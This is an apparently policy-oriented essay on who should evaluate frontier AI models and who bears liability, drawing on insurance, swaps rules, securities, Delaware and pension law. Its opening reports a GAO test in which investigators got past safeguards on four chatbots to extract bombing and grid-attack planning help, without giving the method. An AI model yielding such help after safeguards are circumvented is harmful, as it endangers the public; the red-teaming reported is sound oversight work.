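The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates on behalf of Congress, showed in 2026 that a public body can do some useful testing without permission. At Senator Maggie Hassan's request, GAO investigators secretly tested Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT, using two to plan a bombing and two to plan an attack on the electrical grid. The safeguards on all four stopped some requests, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each in less than 12 hours of testing, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During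 Testing* (2026).

The developers saw the findings and replied in writing, but they couldn't choose the questions or cancel the contract. GAO accepted Anthropic's point that it had run too few trials to compare the products. It ran the tests in the spring, and the results became public on 18 November, after the developers had released newer models. GAO also tested products that anyone could use, so Congress learned little about what an unreleased model might do inside a developer's own network.

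Public evaluators depend on politicians instead of developers. In June 2025 the US Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute as CAISI and described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing. A later administration could change its purpose again. Government evaluation can also be secretive. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that the White House's framework for evaluating frontier models kept the companies covered, the criteria and the "trusted partners" involved secret. Without knowing who the evaluators are, the public can't check whether they are independent of developers.

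Governments also struggle to hire people whom frontier developers want. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes a federally funded laboratory outside the ordinary civil service, because it could compete with industry for staff. That might help with salaries, but testers could still hope to work for the developer later, which would give them a milder form of the conflict of interest faced by evaluators whom developers choose or pay.

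### Insurers with their own money at risk

Weil would have the government require each frontier developer to carry liability insurance up to a set amount. The developer would choose its insurer, but the insurer would examine the developer, or hire an evaluator to do it, and then set a premium and conditions.

The developer pays the insurer, as it would pay an IVO, but the insurer loses money if it is too lenient. Suppose the law requires $500 million of cover, and an insurer estimates a 1% chance each year of a claim for the full amount. It needs about $5 million a year to break even, before expenses. If the true chance is 4%, it will pay out an average of $20 million a year, $15 million more than it planned for. An insurer that regularly accepted developers' optimistic accounts of their own safety would go out of business. An evaluator hired by the insurer would therefore have a client that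 wanted accurate findings.

Weil points to Underwriters Laboratories, which now certifies the safety of many consumer products. Fire insurers backed its creation in 1894, when electricity was new and they were paying for the fires it caused. Insurers can also demand changes while a policy is in force. The Institute for Law & AI gives the example of car insurers that offer safety training and monitor how their customers drive.

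Insurers don't seem eager to do this for AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked US regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to an article in Tech Policy Press. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, attributes the retreat to a lack of information, because insurers can't see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took roughly 20 years to mature and never developed a good way to verify customers' security.

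Weil replies that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before they had any record of losses, and charged more where they were unsure. Policies would last a year, and a major change, such as a new frontier training run, would trigger a fresh assessment. He is probably right that insurers could set a price. The price might be so high that some developers would have to stop work, which Weil regards as the system working as intended. But if the requirement stopped work at a prominent local company, legislators might reduce the required cover.

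A more basic weakness is the limit on cover. If a disaster costs $10 billion, the insurer in the example pays only $500 million, so it has no financial reason to care whether the disaster might cost $1 billion or $10 billion. Weil accepts this and limits his claim to losses that private capital can pay. For larger losses, he suggests requiring all frontier developers to share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them causes, as US nuclear operators do, with the government covering part of the rest. The federal scheme for terrorism losses is capped at $100 billion a year. Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion, about 160 times as much. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests selling bonds whose investors would lose money after an AI disaster, which would add capital but not remove the limit.

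Trout (2024) proposes that the government insure developers directly and charge them a compulsory fee based on their risk, so that it could influence their behaviour without relying on insurers. Officials would then have to judge how dangerous each developer was, which Weil's plan tries to avoid. Trout also notes that the financial argument fails for risks to human existence, because no government could pay for those either.

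Liability insurance pays only when the developer is legally liable. If a safe harbour protects the developer, or if California's rule on purely financial losses leaves the victim without a claim, the insurer loses nothing and has no reason to investigate that risk. Mandatory insurance therefore works best if the developer keeps its full responsibility, as the first view holds.

### If the state's evaluator is wrong

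If California had assigned the evaluator in the hospital example, which tested the model without proper hacking tools, the injured patient could consider suing the developer, the evaluator and the state.

The developer would still have made the release decision, but it would have a better defence than if it had hired the evaluator. Nobody could accuse it of choosing an easy test, so a jury might more readily find that it was reasonable to rely on the result. A court might also hesitate to hold it liable for the carelessness of a firm it could not reject. The defence would fail if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could hack, or if it had noticed that the evaluator lacked the right tools and said nothing.

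The evaluator would probably owe the patient the same duty as before. Getting the job from the state wouldn't by itself protect the evaluator from liability, because California's immunities for public employees don't cover independent contractors. If the evaluator worked directly for the state, the patient might have no claim against the evaluator either.

The state itself would be very hard to sue. A public body in California is liable for an injury only if a statute makes it liable. Under the Government Code, the state is immune when it uses its judgement to grant a licence or approval, and when it carelessly inspects someone else's property for safety hazards. A court would have to decide whether testing a model counts as inspecting property. The state can be liable for a contractor's carelessness, but not if it would have been immune had its own employee made the same mistake.

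The patient would have a better chance if officials had broken a specific rule. California allows claims against a public body that fails to perform a mandatory duty meant to prevent the kind of injury that occurred. If the law barred the state from assigning an evaluator with financial ties to the developer, and officials assigned one anyway, she could argue that those ties led to the bad test. Her claim would be much weaker if the law only required officials to "consider" the evaluator's independence.

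Federal law makes a similar distinction. In *United States v. Varig Airlines* (1984), the Supreme Court rejected claims over a fatal fire on an airliner whose design the government had certified after checking only some of the manufacturer's work, because deciding how thoroughly to check was a policy choice, which the law protects. In *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988), the court allowed a claim by the family of a baby who caught polio from a vaccine, because they alleged that officials had licensed it without test data that the rules required. CAISI could probably rely on *Varig* if its only fault was choosing too few tests.

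State assignment would therefore give officials more influence over safety decisions without making the state pay for their bad choices. The state would probably also be immune if officials had the proposed shutdown power and decided not to use it. The legislature could waive the state's immunity for these evaluations or use a levy on developers to compensate victims, but a waiver would also make officials more cautious about approving anything.

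## The independent representative rule in swaps regulation

Under state assignment, officials, not the developer, would choose the evaluator. American swaps regulation deals with a similar conflict by leaving the choice to the party that needs protection. Before a bank sells a swap to a town, it must have good reason to believe that the town has a competent adviser of its own, and the bank must not have found that adviser for the town.

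### Why towns needed their own advisers

A swap is a contract in which two parties exchange payments that depend on an interest rate, a price or some other measure. Suppose a town owes $100 million at an interest rate that moves with the market. It signs a 20-year swap under which it pays a bank 4% of that amount a year and the bank pays it the market rate. If the market rate rises to 6%, the bank pays the town a net $2 million that year, which covers its interest above 4%. If the rate falls to 1%, the town pays the bank a net $3 million but saves that much on its debt.

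The town could easily overlook the cost of leaving the swap. If the rate fell to 1% soon after signing and both sides expected it to stay there, the town would have to pay about $54 million to cancel the contract. It is also hard for the town to check whether the rate it pays is fair. If a fair rate was 3.9% rather than 4%, the town would overpay by $100,000 a year, and few town councils would notice.

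The bank in this example is a dealer, a firm in the business of offering swaps. It knows what the contract is worth and earns more when the town pays too much, so it has a conflict of interest when the town relies on its advice.

Jefferson County, Alabama, bought swaps from JPMorgan in the early 2000s to manage its sewer debt. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) alleged that JPMorgan's securities arm made more than $8 million in undisclosed payments to friends of county commissioners to win the county's business, and recovered the cost by charging the county higher rates on the swaps. JPMorgan settled in 2009 without admitting the allegations. It paid $75 million and gave up $647 million in termination fees it had claimed from the county. The county still filed for bankruptcy in 2011.

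In 2010, Congress responded to the financial crisis with the Dodd-Frank Act, which gave extra protection to "special entities". These are federal agencies, states, cities, counties and other public bodies, pension and other employee benefit plans, and endowments. This protection is in addition to the legal test that anyone buying a swap outside the main regulated exchanges must meet, which is designed to keep out unsophisticated buyers.

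The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most US swaps, wrote the detailed rules. The CFTC's *Business Conduct Standards for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants With Counterparties* (2012) reports that the agency received more than 120 written comments on its proposals, many of them about special entities. The agency also said it did not believe the rules made dealers fiduciaries, so a dealer can still pursue its own profit, and the rules are meant to ensure that someone else looks after the client.

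### When a dealer takes on an adviser's duty

Rule 23.434, on "institutional suitability", applies when a dealer recommends a swap to a customer that isn't a dealer or similar firm. The dealer must take reasonable steps to understand the swap's risks and rewards. It must also have a reasonable basis for believing that the swap suits that customer, which means learning about the customer's aims and how much it could afford to lose.

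The rule has a safe harbour for the duty to judge whether the swap suits the customer. The CFTC (2025) reissued the rule with some changes in December 2025 but kept the four conditions:

- The dealer reasonably determines that the customer, or an agent who decides for it, can evaluate the risks independently.
- The customer or its agent states in writing that it is using its own judgement.
- The dealer states in writing that it is acting as the other party to the contract and isn't assessing whether the swap is suitable.
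- If the dealer is advising a special entity, it also complies with rule 23.440.

The safe harbour doesn't cover the duty to understand the product, so a dealer that recommends a swap it doesn't understand breaks the rule, whatever the customer has signed.

A dealer's message can be a recommendation even if it doesn't use the word. Under guidance printed with the Code of Federal Regulations' *Business Conduct Standards for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants* (2020), the CFTC looks at whether a customer would reasonably see the message as a "call to action". The more closely the dealer has tailored the message to one customer, the more likely it is to count as a recommendation.

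Under Rule 23.440, a dealer "acts as an advisor" when it recommends a swap tailored to the particular needs of a special entity, such as a city. A swap designed around one city's sewer debt would qualify, but a brochure sent to every city in the state probably wouldn't. A dealer acting as an advisor must reasonably determine that the swap is in the city's best interests. It must also make reasonable efforts to learn about the city's finances, future funding needs, tax status, experience with swaps and ability to withstand market changes.

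A dealer can avoid becoming an adviser. With any special entity, it can do so by meeting these conditions:

- It gives no opinion on whether the client should enter the swap.
- It tells the client that it isn't undertaking to act in the client's best interests.
- The client states in writing that it won't rely on the dealer's recommendations and will rely on a qualified independent representative.

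Private pension plans have another route, based on the fiduciary that pension law already requires them to have. The fiduciary states that it won't rely on the dealer's recommendations, and the plan states that a fiduciary will evaluate any recommendation before the deal. This route doesn't require the dealer to withhold its opinion.

Outside private pension plans, a dealer protects itself by giving less advice, even if it understands the swap better than anyone else involved. That is reasonable if the client's representative is good enough to make up for the advice the dealer withholds.

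### Who can be a representative

Rule 23.450 covers the representative, and it applies even when the dealer recommends nothing. A dealer that offers a swap to a special entity must have a reasonable basis for believing that the client has a representative who:

- knows enough to evaluate the swap and its risks;
- has no disqualifying record under the CFTC's registration rules;
- is independent of the dealer;
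- undertakes to act in the client's best interests;
- gives the client appropriate information in good time;
- evaluates whether the price is fair and the swap is appropriate; and
- faces legal limits on political contributions, if the client is a state, a local body or a government pension plan.

For a private pension plan, the dealer only has to believe that the representative is a fiduciary under pension law.

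The limits on political contributions don't apply if the representative is the client's own employee. A city treasurer who understood swaps could therefore be the representative. Independence in this rule means independence from the dealer, and the representative is supposed to be on the client's side.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for swap entities acting as counterparties to Special Entities* treats a representative as independent if it meets five conditions:

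1. **No recent job with the dealer.** It isn't an "associated person" of the dealer (broadly, someone who sells swaps for it or supervises those who do) and wasn't one in the year before it began representing the client on the swap.
2. **No shared leadership or large stake.** Neither is a "principal" of the other, such as a director, a top executive or a major shareholder.
3. **Open about conflicts.** It tells the client in good time about every material conflict of interest, and follows policies designed to manage and reduce those conflicts.
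4. **No control.** Neither controls the other, and nobody else controls both.
5. **No introduction.** The dealer didn't refer, recommend or introduce it to the client within a year of its representing the client on the swap.

These conditions don't stop the dealer from paying the representative. A payment would create a conflict that must be disclosed and managed, and it might also be hard to reconcile with the duty to act in the client's best interests. The bar on introductions is stricter because disclosure doesn't make an introduction acceptable.

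Investigating each client's adviser would be awkward and expensive for a dealer, so rule 23.450 has its own safe harbour. The client states in writing that it followed, in good faith, written policies for choosing and monitoring a qualified representative. The representative tells both the client and the dealer in writing that it has policies designed to meet the requirements, that it passes the independence test and that it has an enforceable legal obligation to comply. The rule then treats the dealer as having a reasonable basis for believing that the representative meets the requirements.

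The dealer can't rely on a written statement if the dealer has information that would make a reasonable person question it. Suppose the dealer's head of sales introduced the representative to the city's finance director in March. If the representative signs a statement of independence in June, the dealer has reason to know that the statement is false.

A dealer might also want to reject a representative who negotiates hard. If it decides that it has no reasonable basis for accepting a representative, it must write down why and send the decision to its chief compliance officer, who checks that the dealer has a "substantial, unbiased basis" for it.

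The SEC regulates security-based swaps, such as contracts tied to a single company's shares or debt. Dodd-Frank gave the SEC business conduct provisions that the CFTC called "virtually identical" to its own, and the SEC adopted its rules in 2016. Rule 15Fh-5 is the counterpart of the CFTC's Rule 23.450. According to the SEC's *2025 Rules 15Fh-1 through 15Fh-6 and 15Fk-1 Supporting Statement* (2025), a dealer must reasonably believe that a special entity has an independent representative who knows enough to evaluate the deal, has no statutory disqualification and undertakes to act in the entity's best interests.

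### Standard forms and the 2025 changes

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), an industry body, published a standard agreement in 2012 that contains the statements the safe harbours require. An organisation that joins makes those statements to every other participant with which it has swap documents. More than 32,000 organisations of all kinds have joined. The CFTC concluded in 2025 that "all or nearly all" special entities dealing with swap dealers had made the statements.

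Critics can call these statements boilerplate. A city finance office may sign one set of forms on a lawyer's advice, years before a particular swap, and not reconsider whether its representative is any good. The rules allow the statements to cover later swaps if the client promises to report material changes. Dealers' disclosures have become standardised too. SIFMA's *Interest Rate Swaps Model Risk Disclosure* (2021), a securities industry trade association's template, has blanks for the parties' details and an instruction to delete the drafting notes before sending it.

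The number of signatures doesn't show whether the criticism is right, because nearly everyone would sign whether the rule had led every city to hire a good adviser or the form was a formality that nobody read. A better test would be how often representatives talk clients out of swaps, or how often dealers question a statement they receive. Even if the form is a formality, a representative that has accepted a legal duty to the city in writing will find it harder to deny that duty if the city later sues.

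The CFTC interpreted the number of signatures more favourably and used it as one reason to relax the rules. Its revisions took effect on 29 January 2026 and mainly concern swaps that both sides intend to clear at once, so that each side then deals only with a clearing house instead of with the other. The agency reasoned that these swaps are standardised, that clients can learn their prices and risks from other sources, and that the dealer has no continuing relationship with the client.

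The revisions changed the protections for special entities in several ways:

- Rules 23.434 and 23.450 no longer apply to such a swap if the client makes it on a recognised trading platform. A dealer that knows it is trading with a city there doesn't have to consider whether the city has a representative.
- Rule 23.440 no longer applies to such a swap on a platform if the dealer doesn't know that the client is a special entity, even if it knows the client's name.
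- An adviser registered with the CFTC is disqualified as a representative only if the agency has acted against its registration. Previously, grounds for such action were enough.
- Dealers no longer have to tell clients the mid-market price, which showed how much the dealer was adding for itself.
- Dealers no longer have to offer clients an analysis of how the swap would perform under different conditions, including a severe downturn.

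The agency found that clients rarely asked for the analysis and concluded that it was of little use to them. Its estimate of the paperwork savings allows for another explanation, that dealers may have been unwilling to deal with clients that wanted one. All four comment letters on the package were broadly supportive, and none addressed the changes to 23.450.

The five-part independence test and the safe harbour in 23.450 are the same as in the 2020 edition, apart from some terminology. They still apply in full when a city negotiates an uncleared swap directly with a dealer, the kind of deal where the city most needs help.

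### Who would be the client in AI

It isn't clear that anyone has published a proposal to apply this rule to AI. The main plans for outside evaluation rely on licences, pooled fees or insurance instead. If lawmakers borrowed the rule, the developer would take the dealer's place and the evaluator would take the representative's, but it would be difficult to choose who takes the town's place.

An evaluator could represent the developer's board. Directors depend on executives for information about a model, much as a town depends on a swap dealer, and an evaluator who reported to the board could correct an overly favorable account. But the board belongs to the company that profits from the release, so this would be like giving the dealer's directors a representative and leaving the town without one. It could improve the company's decision, but it wouldn't give anyone outside the company an adviser.

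The rule fits a business or government customer much better. A city hospital buying a model to draft medication orders signs a contract, depends on what the developer tells it and can refuse to buy. It would count as a special entity if it were buying a swap. An evaluator working for the hospital could test the model on the hospital's own tasks and advise whether to buy it.

Many customers could not afford their own evaluator. An adviser's fee of $50,000 is small beside a $100 million swap, but it would be too much for a dental clinic that pays a monthly subscription for a coding agent. A trade association could hire one evaluator for all its members, though that evaluator would know less about any one clinic.

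The public is the most important candidate for representation and the hardest to fit into the rule. The patient who was injured when a criminal used a model against her hospital had no contract with the developer and couldn't choose a representative, so someone else, probably the state, would have to choose one for her. The representative would also struggle to say what the public's best interests required. A town wants a suitable swap at a fair price, but the public includes people whom a medical model would help and people whom the same model might endanger, and they may want opposite things.

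### A developer picks the evaluator

Suppose a developer hires a small evaluation firm in March to test a medical model, and the developer's fees make up 40% of the firm's income. In June the developer introduces the firm to the city hospital and suggests that the hospital use it as its independent representative. The table compares this evaluator with one that the hospital finds on its own.

| Condition | Evaluator the developer picked | Evaluator the hospital picked |
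|---|---|---|
| No recent job with the developer | Passes, because it is a separate firm and none of its staff worked for the developer in the past year | Passes on the same facts |
| No shared leadership or large stake | Passes | Passes |
| Open about conflicts | Passes if it tells the hospital about the 40% and follows a policy for managing the conflict | Passes if it discloses any past work for the developer |
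| No control | Probably passes, because a large customer doesn't usually control a firm | Passes |
| No introduction | Fails, because the developer introduced it in June | Passes |

The first evaluator has another problem, separate from the independence test. Its contract is with the developer, so even if it tested the model honestly and well, it hasn't undertaken to act in the hospital's best interests.

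The developer might let the hospital choose from a shortlist of five firms. That would still be a recommendation, and the developer could leave off the firm most likely to find faults. If the chosen firm waited a year before representing the hospital, it would satisfy the wording of the introduction rule. But it would still depend on the developer for much of its income, and by then the developer might have replaced the model.

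The arrangement passes if the hospital finds the evaluator itself:

1. The hospital chooses from a public register of qualified evaluators that the developer doesn't control. California's planned list of independent verification organisations could serve this purpose if the state makes it public.
2. The hospital signs the contract, which requires the evaluator to act in the hospital's best interests and tell it about any conflicts.
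3. The hospital pays. If it needs help with the cost, the developer can reduce the model's price by a fixed amount before the hospital chooses, so that the discount doesn't depend on the choice.
4. The developer offers the same access and confidentiality terms to every evaluator on the register.
5. The evaluator tests the model for the hospital's intended use and reports to the hospital first.

The hospital might still choose the firm that earns 40% of its income from the developer. If the developer had never recommended the firm or introduced it to the hospital, the firm could meet all five conditions by disclosing and managing the conflict. An AI version would therefore need a limit on income from the developer, which the swaps rule doesn't include.

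The bar on introductions could also backfire. There are few good AI evaluators, and developers often name the ones they work with in public announcements. If naming an evaluator counted as recommending it, a developer could disqualify a firm it feared by praising it. Lawmakers could avoid this by counting only recommendations or introductions made to a particular customer, or by letting a customer keep an evaluator it chose before the developer mentioned that firm.

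### What would carry over

The clearest lesson from the swaps rule is that an evaluator should owe a duty to the person it is supposed to protect. An evaluator paid by a developer can do careful work and still have no obligation to tell a hospital that the model is wrong for it. If the evaluator worked for the hospital, it would have to say so. The hospital would also have a stronger claim if the evaluator were careless, because the law limits claims by strangers who rely on someone else's report, and those limits don't apply to clients.

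The review by the chief compliance officer would also be useful for AI evaluations. A developer could refuse access to a critical evaluator and blame security or a lack of staff time. Under a similar rule, it would have to record its reasons and send them to a senior officer, who would check them for bias. The officer might still side with the company, as its employee, so a regulator should be able to see the records.

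A similar safe harbour for AI developers would protect them much less than some might hope. In swaps, it settles only whether the dealer had enough reason to believe that the client had a proper representative. Other laws still apply, and the dealer may not defraud anyone. A developer with such a safe harbour would avoid a penalty for failing to check the hospital's evaluator, but an injured patient could still sue it for negligence. The March 2025 version of SB 813 would have defeated the patient's claim unless the developer had acted intentionally. Other safe harbours in finance protect different decisions and set different conditions.

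Lawmakers would need to require more than signatures to keep the safe harbour from becoming boilerplate. A developer could state in its standard terms that every customer has independent advice, and thousands of customers would click to accept. The rule could instead require the evaluator to name the model version it tested and the test date, and a regulator could check a sample of the reports. It could also require a new statement after each major update, since a test of last year's model may reveal little about this year's.

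If an AI version of the rule let developers avoid an adviser's duty by giving no opinion, a developer that knew its model was unreliable with children's doses might decline to discuss whether it suited a children's ward. In swaps, the client's representative can often work out a contract's value from market prices. An AI evaluator may have no comparable source, because the developer holds the test results and controls access to the unreleased model. The AI version should therefore require developers to disclose known dangers whether or not the customer has a representative. Under the swaps rules, dealers must still disclose the material risks of swaps they negotiate directly.

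The hospital could also lose some of its legal protection by signing a statement that it won't rely on the developer's recommendations. Negligent misrepresentation depends on reliance, so the developer could use the statement to argue against a later claim. That may be acceptable for a large hospital with a good evaluator, but it would be much less fair to a small clinic whose representative had spent an afternoon on the model.

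The largest difference is that if its representative advises against a swap, a town can turn it down and owe nothing. The hospital can also turn down a model its evaluator advises against, but the developer can still release the model and a criminal can still use it against the hospital. The injured patient has even less protection, because nobody asked for her consent.

If a state appointed a representative for the public, it would have to decide what happened when that representative advised against a release. If the developer could go ahead anyway, the public would have no power to act on the advice. If the state could refuse, developers would in effect need a licence to release a model. Congress didn't have to settle this for swaps because it could leave the decision to the town.

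## Reliance on experts in securities, company and pension law

The swaps rule protects a town by ensuring that it has its own adviser. Other financial laws cover someone closer to an AI developer's position, who makes a decision relying partly on an expert and faces a lawsuit if the expert was wrong. The hospital example, with one fact added, shows how four of these laws divide responsibility.

In that example, an evaluator tested a model without a real attacker's tools and missed its hacking ability. A criminal then used the model in an attack that injured a hospital patient. In this version, two of the developer's engineers suspect that the missing tools spoiled the test, and they email the head of safety before the board approves the release. Under most of these laws, the outcome depends heavily on who read the email.

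### Section 11 and the expert's consent

A company that sells shares or bonds to the American public usually has to file a registration statement describing its business and finances. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 (*Civil liabilities on account of false registration statement* in the U.S. Code) lets investors sue if the statement contained a significant falsehood when it took effect, generally without having to prove that they read it or that anyone was careless. They can sue the company, its directors, everyone who signed the statement, the underwriters (the banks that sell the securities) and any expert who agreed to be named as having certified part of it.

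The company can't defend itself by showing that it was careful. The others can, but they have to prove it:

- An expert must have investigated its own part reasonably and had good grounds to believe it.
- Directors, signers and underwriters may rely on the expert's part without investigating, as long as they believed it and had no reasonable ground for doubt.
- For everything else in the statement, directors, signers and underwriters must investigate as carefully as a prudent person managing their own property.

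The Act also requires the company to file the expert's written consent, so it can't cite an auditor as an expert without permission. If the company misquotes the auditor, the auditor has a defence. Judges hearing negligence claims against accountants had worried about liability to an unlimited number of strangers. Section 11 lets strangers sue, but the accountant knows in advance that they will be buyers of these securities.

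The leading case is the Southern District of New York's *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp* (1968). BarChris, which built bowling alleys, raised about $3.3 million by selling bonds in May 1961 and was bankrupt by the end of the following year. Its registration statement listed about $6.9 million of unfilled orders, of which at most $2.4 million were real. It also did not disclose that some of the money would go to repaying loans from the company's officers.

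The judge ruled that the auditor, Peat Marwick, was the only expert, and only for the accounts up to the end of 1960. The lawyers who drafted the statement weren't experts in this sense. One defendant, the treasurer, knew that some of the 1960 figures were wrong, so he "could not shut his eyes to the facts" and rely on the auditor. The treasurer said he had truthfully answered every question the lawyers and auditors asked. The judge found that he had withheld information, and added that telling them everything wouldn't have excused him.

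Two outside directors had joined the board a month before the sale. They could rely on the auditor for the 1960 figures, but their defence failed on the rest because they had only asked the managers whether it was correct. One of them had thought that the auditor was responsible for all the figures. Another director, a lawyer, had written much of the statement and honestly believed it, but he never asked to see the contracts behind the $6.9 million. The judge expected him to check what he could easily have checked, but not to carry out an audit.

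The auditor, Peat Marwick, also lost. An expert's defence under Section 11 depends on what the expert had reason to believe on the day the statement took effect, so auditors check for changes since their audit. Peat Marwick's accountant made this check but accepted the managers' answers too readily, and the judge found that he fell below the ordinary standards of his profession.

A law that copied section 11 for AI would make the developer sign a public statement about the model before release, and let people harmed by the model sue if the statement was false. In the hospital example, the developer would have to pay however careful it had been. If the head of safety signed the statement after reading the email, he would be in the same position as BarChris's treasurer. Directors who knew nothing of the email could rely on the evaluator's finding about hacking, but would have to check the developer's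 own claims about its safeguards. The evaluator would have to prove that it was reasonable to test without the tools. If the developer had improved the model after the test, the evaluator would have to test again or refuse its consent.

A board that did see the email is a harder case. WorldCom, a telecoms company, sold $16.9 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001 while hiding a large part of its costs. Investors sued the banks that had sold the bonds, and the banks replied that they were entitled to rely on Arthur Andersen's audit. The law firm Proskauer's client note *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* describes the December 2004 ruling, in which the judge wrote that reliance on an audit "may not be blind" and that a "red flag" is any information that removes a defendant's confidence in the audited figures.

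The investors pointed to a red flag in the audited accounts. WorldCom's main operating cost was a much smaller share of revenue than at its two closest competitors, Sprint and AT&T. The judge left a jury to decide whether a careful banker would have asked why. She didn't expect banks to repeat audits, but suggested that they could consult accounting experts about unusual methods. The banks settled before trial. BLB&G's *In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation*, a page by the investors' lawyers, puts the total recovered at nearly $6.2 billion.

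The engineers' email would be a strong red flag because it identified a specific defect in the test. Directors who read it wouldn't have to repeat the evaluation, but they would have to ask the evaluator about the tools. Even without the email, the result might look odd if the model matched its rivals at programming but scored far below them at hacking. A director who had seen both scores should want to know how the evaluator had tested the model.

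Section 11's limit on liability would be difficult to copy. Investors can't recover more than the price at which the securities went on sale, so Peat Marwick could work out the most it might owe before it signed. An AI evaluator could do the same only if lawmakers capped its liability, because the harm a model can do has no such ceiling.

Experts can also refuse consent. For nearly thirty years, an SEC rule let companies quote credit ratings in registration statements without making the rating agencies liable as experts. Congress repealed the rule in July 2010, and the agencies refused to be named. Prospectuses for some loan-backed bonds had to disclose the bonds' ratings, so companies couldn't sell those bonds. Within days, the SEC let companies leave the ratings out. If AI evaluators refused consent, a state would have to choose between blocking releases and dropping the requirement.

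Section 11 lets directors or experts avoid liability if, before the registration statement takes effect, they resign and tell both the company and the SEC in writing that they won't be responsible for it. An AI evaluator that discovered the engineers' doubts could do the same, which would alert the regulator to a problem before the release.

### What Delaware expects of directors

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations. Section 141(e) of Delaware's company law fully protects directors who rely in good faith on reports from the company's staff or outside experts. For an outside expert, the directors must reasonably believe that the subject is within the expert's competence, and the company must have chosen the expert with reasonable care.

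In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's supreme court found directors grossly negligent after they approved the sale of their company without a proper report. Jerome Van Gorkom, the chief executive of the railcar company Trans Union, had arranged to sell it for $55 a share. He described the deal to the board in a 20-minute talk, and the directors approved it after about two hours, without a written valuation or a copy of the agreement. The court refused to apply section 141(e) to the talk because Van Gorkom hadn't studied the agreement himself. The case settled for about $23.5 million. According to the Alberta Law Reform Institute (2020), some observers thought that courts had begun to interfere in business decisions, while others thought that the judges had merely applied the existing rule.

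Delaware's legislature responded in 1986 by allowing a company's charter to excuse its directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Most large companies have adopted such a clause.

A board that reads a written report from a well-chosen evaluator is in a much better position than Trans Union's directors were. In *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), Delaware's supreme court listed ways for shareholders to overcome the protection for directors who rely on experts, such as showing that the directors didn't actually rely on the expert, or that the problem was so obvious that ignoring it was grossly negligent whatever the expert advised. Directors who had read the engineers' email would be vulnerable on the second point, but the charter might still protect them from paying damages unless they had acted in bad faith.

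Section 11 gives directors an awkward incentive, because they are safer relying on an evaluator if nobody brings them bad news. Delaware partly corrects this through the duty of oversight from *In re Caremark* (1996). Directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious problems to the board, and must not consciously ignore those problems. The standard is easy to meet, and most lawsuits fail. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's supreme court let shareholders sue the directors of the ice-cream maker Blue Bell, whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. The board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. The directors pointed to the company's compliance with food regulations and to inspections, but the court held that these didn't show that the board itself was monitoring safety.

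An AI company's board could make the same mistake by relying on an outside evaluation as its only way of learning about risks. If engineers could reach the directors only through the head of safety, shareholders could argue that the board had failed to set up a proper reporting system. The head of safety might also be liable, since a Delaware court held in 2023 that company officers, too, have a duty to report red flags upwards.

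All these duties are owed to the company and its shareholders. Any damages would usually go to the company, not directly to the patient. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh the interests of people the company affects as well as shareholders' profits. But the statute gives those people no right to sue over how the directors weigh their interests.

### Handing over the decision in pension law

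The trustees of a private American pension plan can be personally liable for its losses if they manage it carelessly. The Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) lets them avoid much of this liability by appointing an investment manager. The manager must be a registered adviser, bank or insurer with the power to buy and sell the plan's assets, and must accept in writing that it is a fiduciary. The trustees then aren't liable for the manager's decisions, unless they knowingly take part in a breach of duty or help to hide one.

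Whoever appoints the manager must choose it prudently and keep checking its work. In *Tibble v. Edison International* (2015), employees complained that their plan had paid for expensive versions of investment funds when identical, cheaper ones were available. They had sued too late over the original choice of some funds, but the Supreme Court held that fiduciaries have a separate, continuing duty to monitor investments and remove bad ones. The case concerned funds, but the US Department of Labor has told plans since 1975 to review the people they appoint at reasonable intervals.

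Fiduciaries who only take an expert's advice keep responsibility for the decision. In *Howard v. Shay* (1996), a federal appeals court considered trustees who had sold an employee plan's shares on the strength of an accounting firm's valuation. It held that people in their position must:

1. investigate the expert's qualifications;
2. give the expert complete and accurate information; and
3. make sure that it is reasonable to rely on the advice.

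An AI evaluator that writes a report is like the accounting firm in *Howard*. Under the ERISA approach, the developer and its board would remain responsible for the release and would have to show that they had taken all three steps. They would probably fail at the second if nobody had told the evaluator about the engineers' doubts, and at the third if the board had read the email and done nothing.

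To shed liability as pension trustees can, the developer would have to give the evaluator the power to refuse the release, and the evaluator would have to accept that duty in writing. The developer would still have to choose the evaluator carefully and watch for signs of poor work, such as the email. Few evaluators would probably accept this without a lot of insurance. But the arrangement is fairer than some safe harbours, because the developer gives up control in return for protection. Under the March 2025 version of SB 813, the developer would have been shielded from most of the liability while still deciding whether to release.

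### A second opinion when the underwriter has a conflict

Rule 5121 of FINRA, the private body that regulates American brokerage firms, covers underwriters with conflicts of interest. An underwriter has a conflict if, for instance, it is selling its own securities, it controls the company that issues them, or at least 5% of the money raised will repay its own loans to that company. The offering must disclose the conflict prominently. A qualified independent underwriter must also take part unless there is another safeguard, such as an unconflicted lead underwriter or an established market for the securities.

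The independent underwriter must have no conflict and have underwritten at least three similar offerings in the previous three years. It helps to prepare the registration statement, makes its own investigation and accepts an underwriter's liability under section 11. Until 2009 it also had to give an opinion on the price, and the securities couldn't be sold to the public for more than it recommended. Now it investigates only whether the statement is accurate and leaves investors to judge the price.

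Rule 5121 lets the conflicted bank choose the independent underwriter, which the swaps rule would not allow. It relies on the underwriter's fear of liability, which *BarChris* shows is reasonable. Seven of the eight investment banks that sold the bonds made no enquiries because they trusted the lead bank, Drexel. Drexel had asked sensible questions but hadn't verified the answers, and all eight banks were liable.

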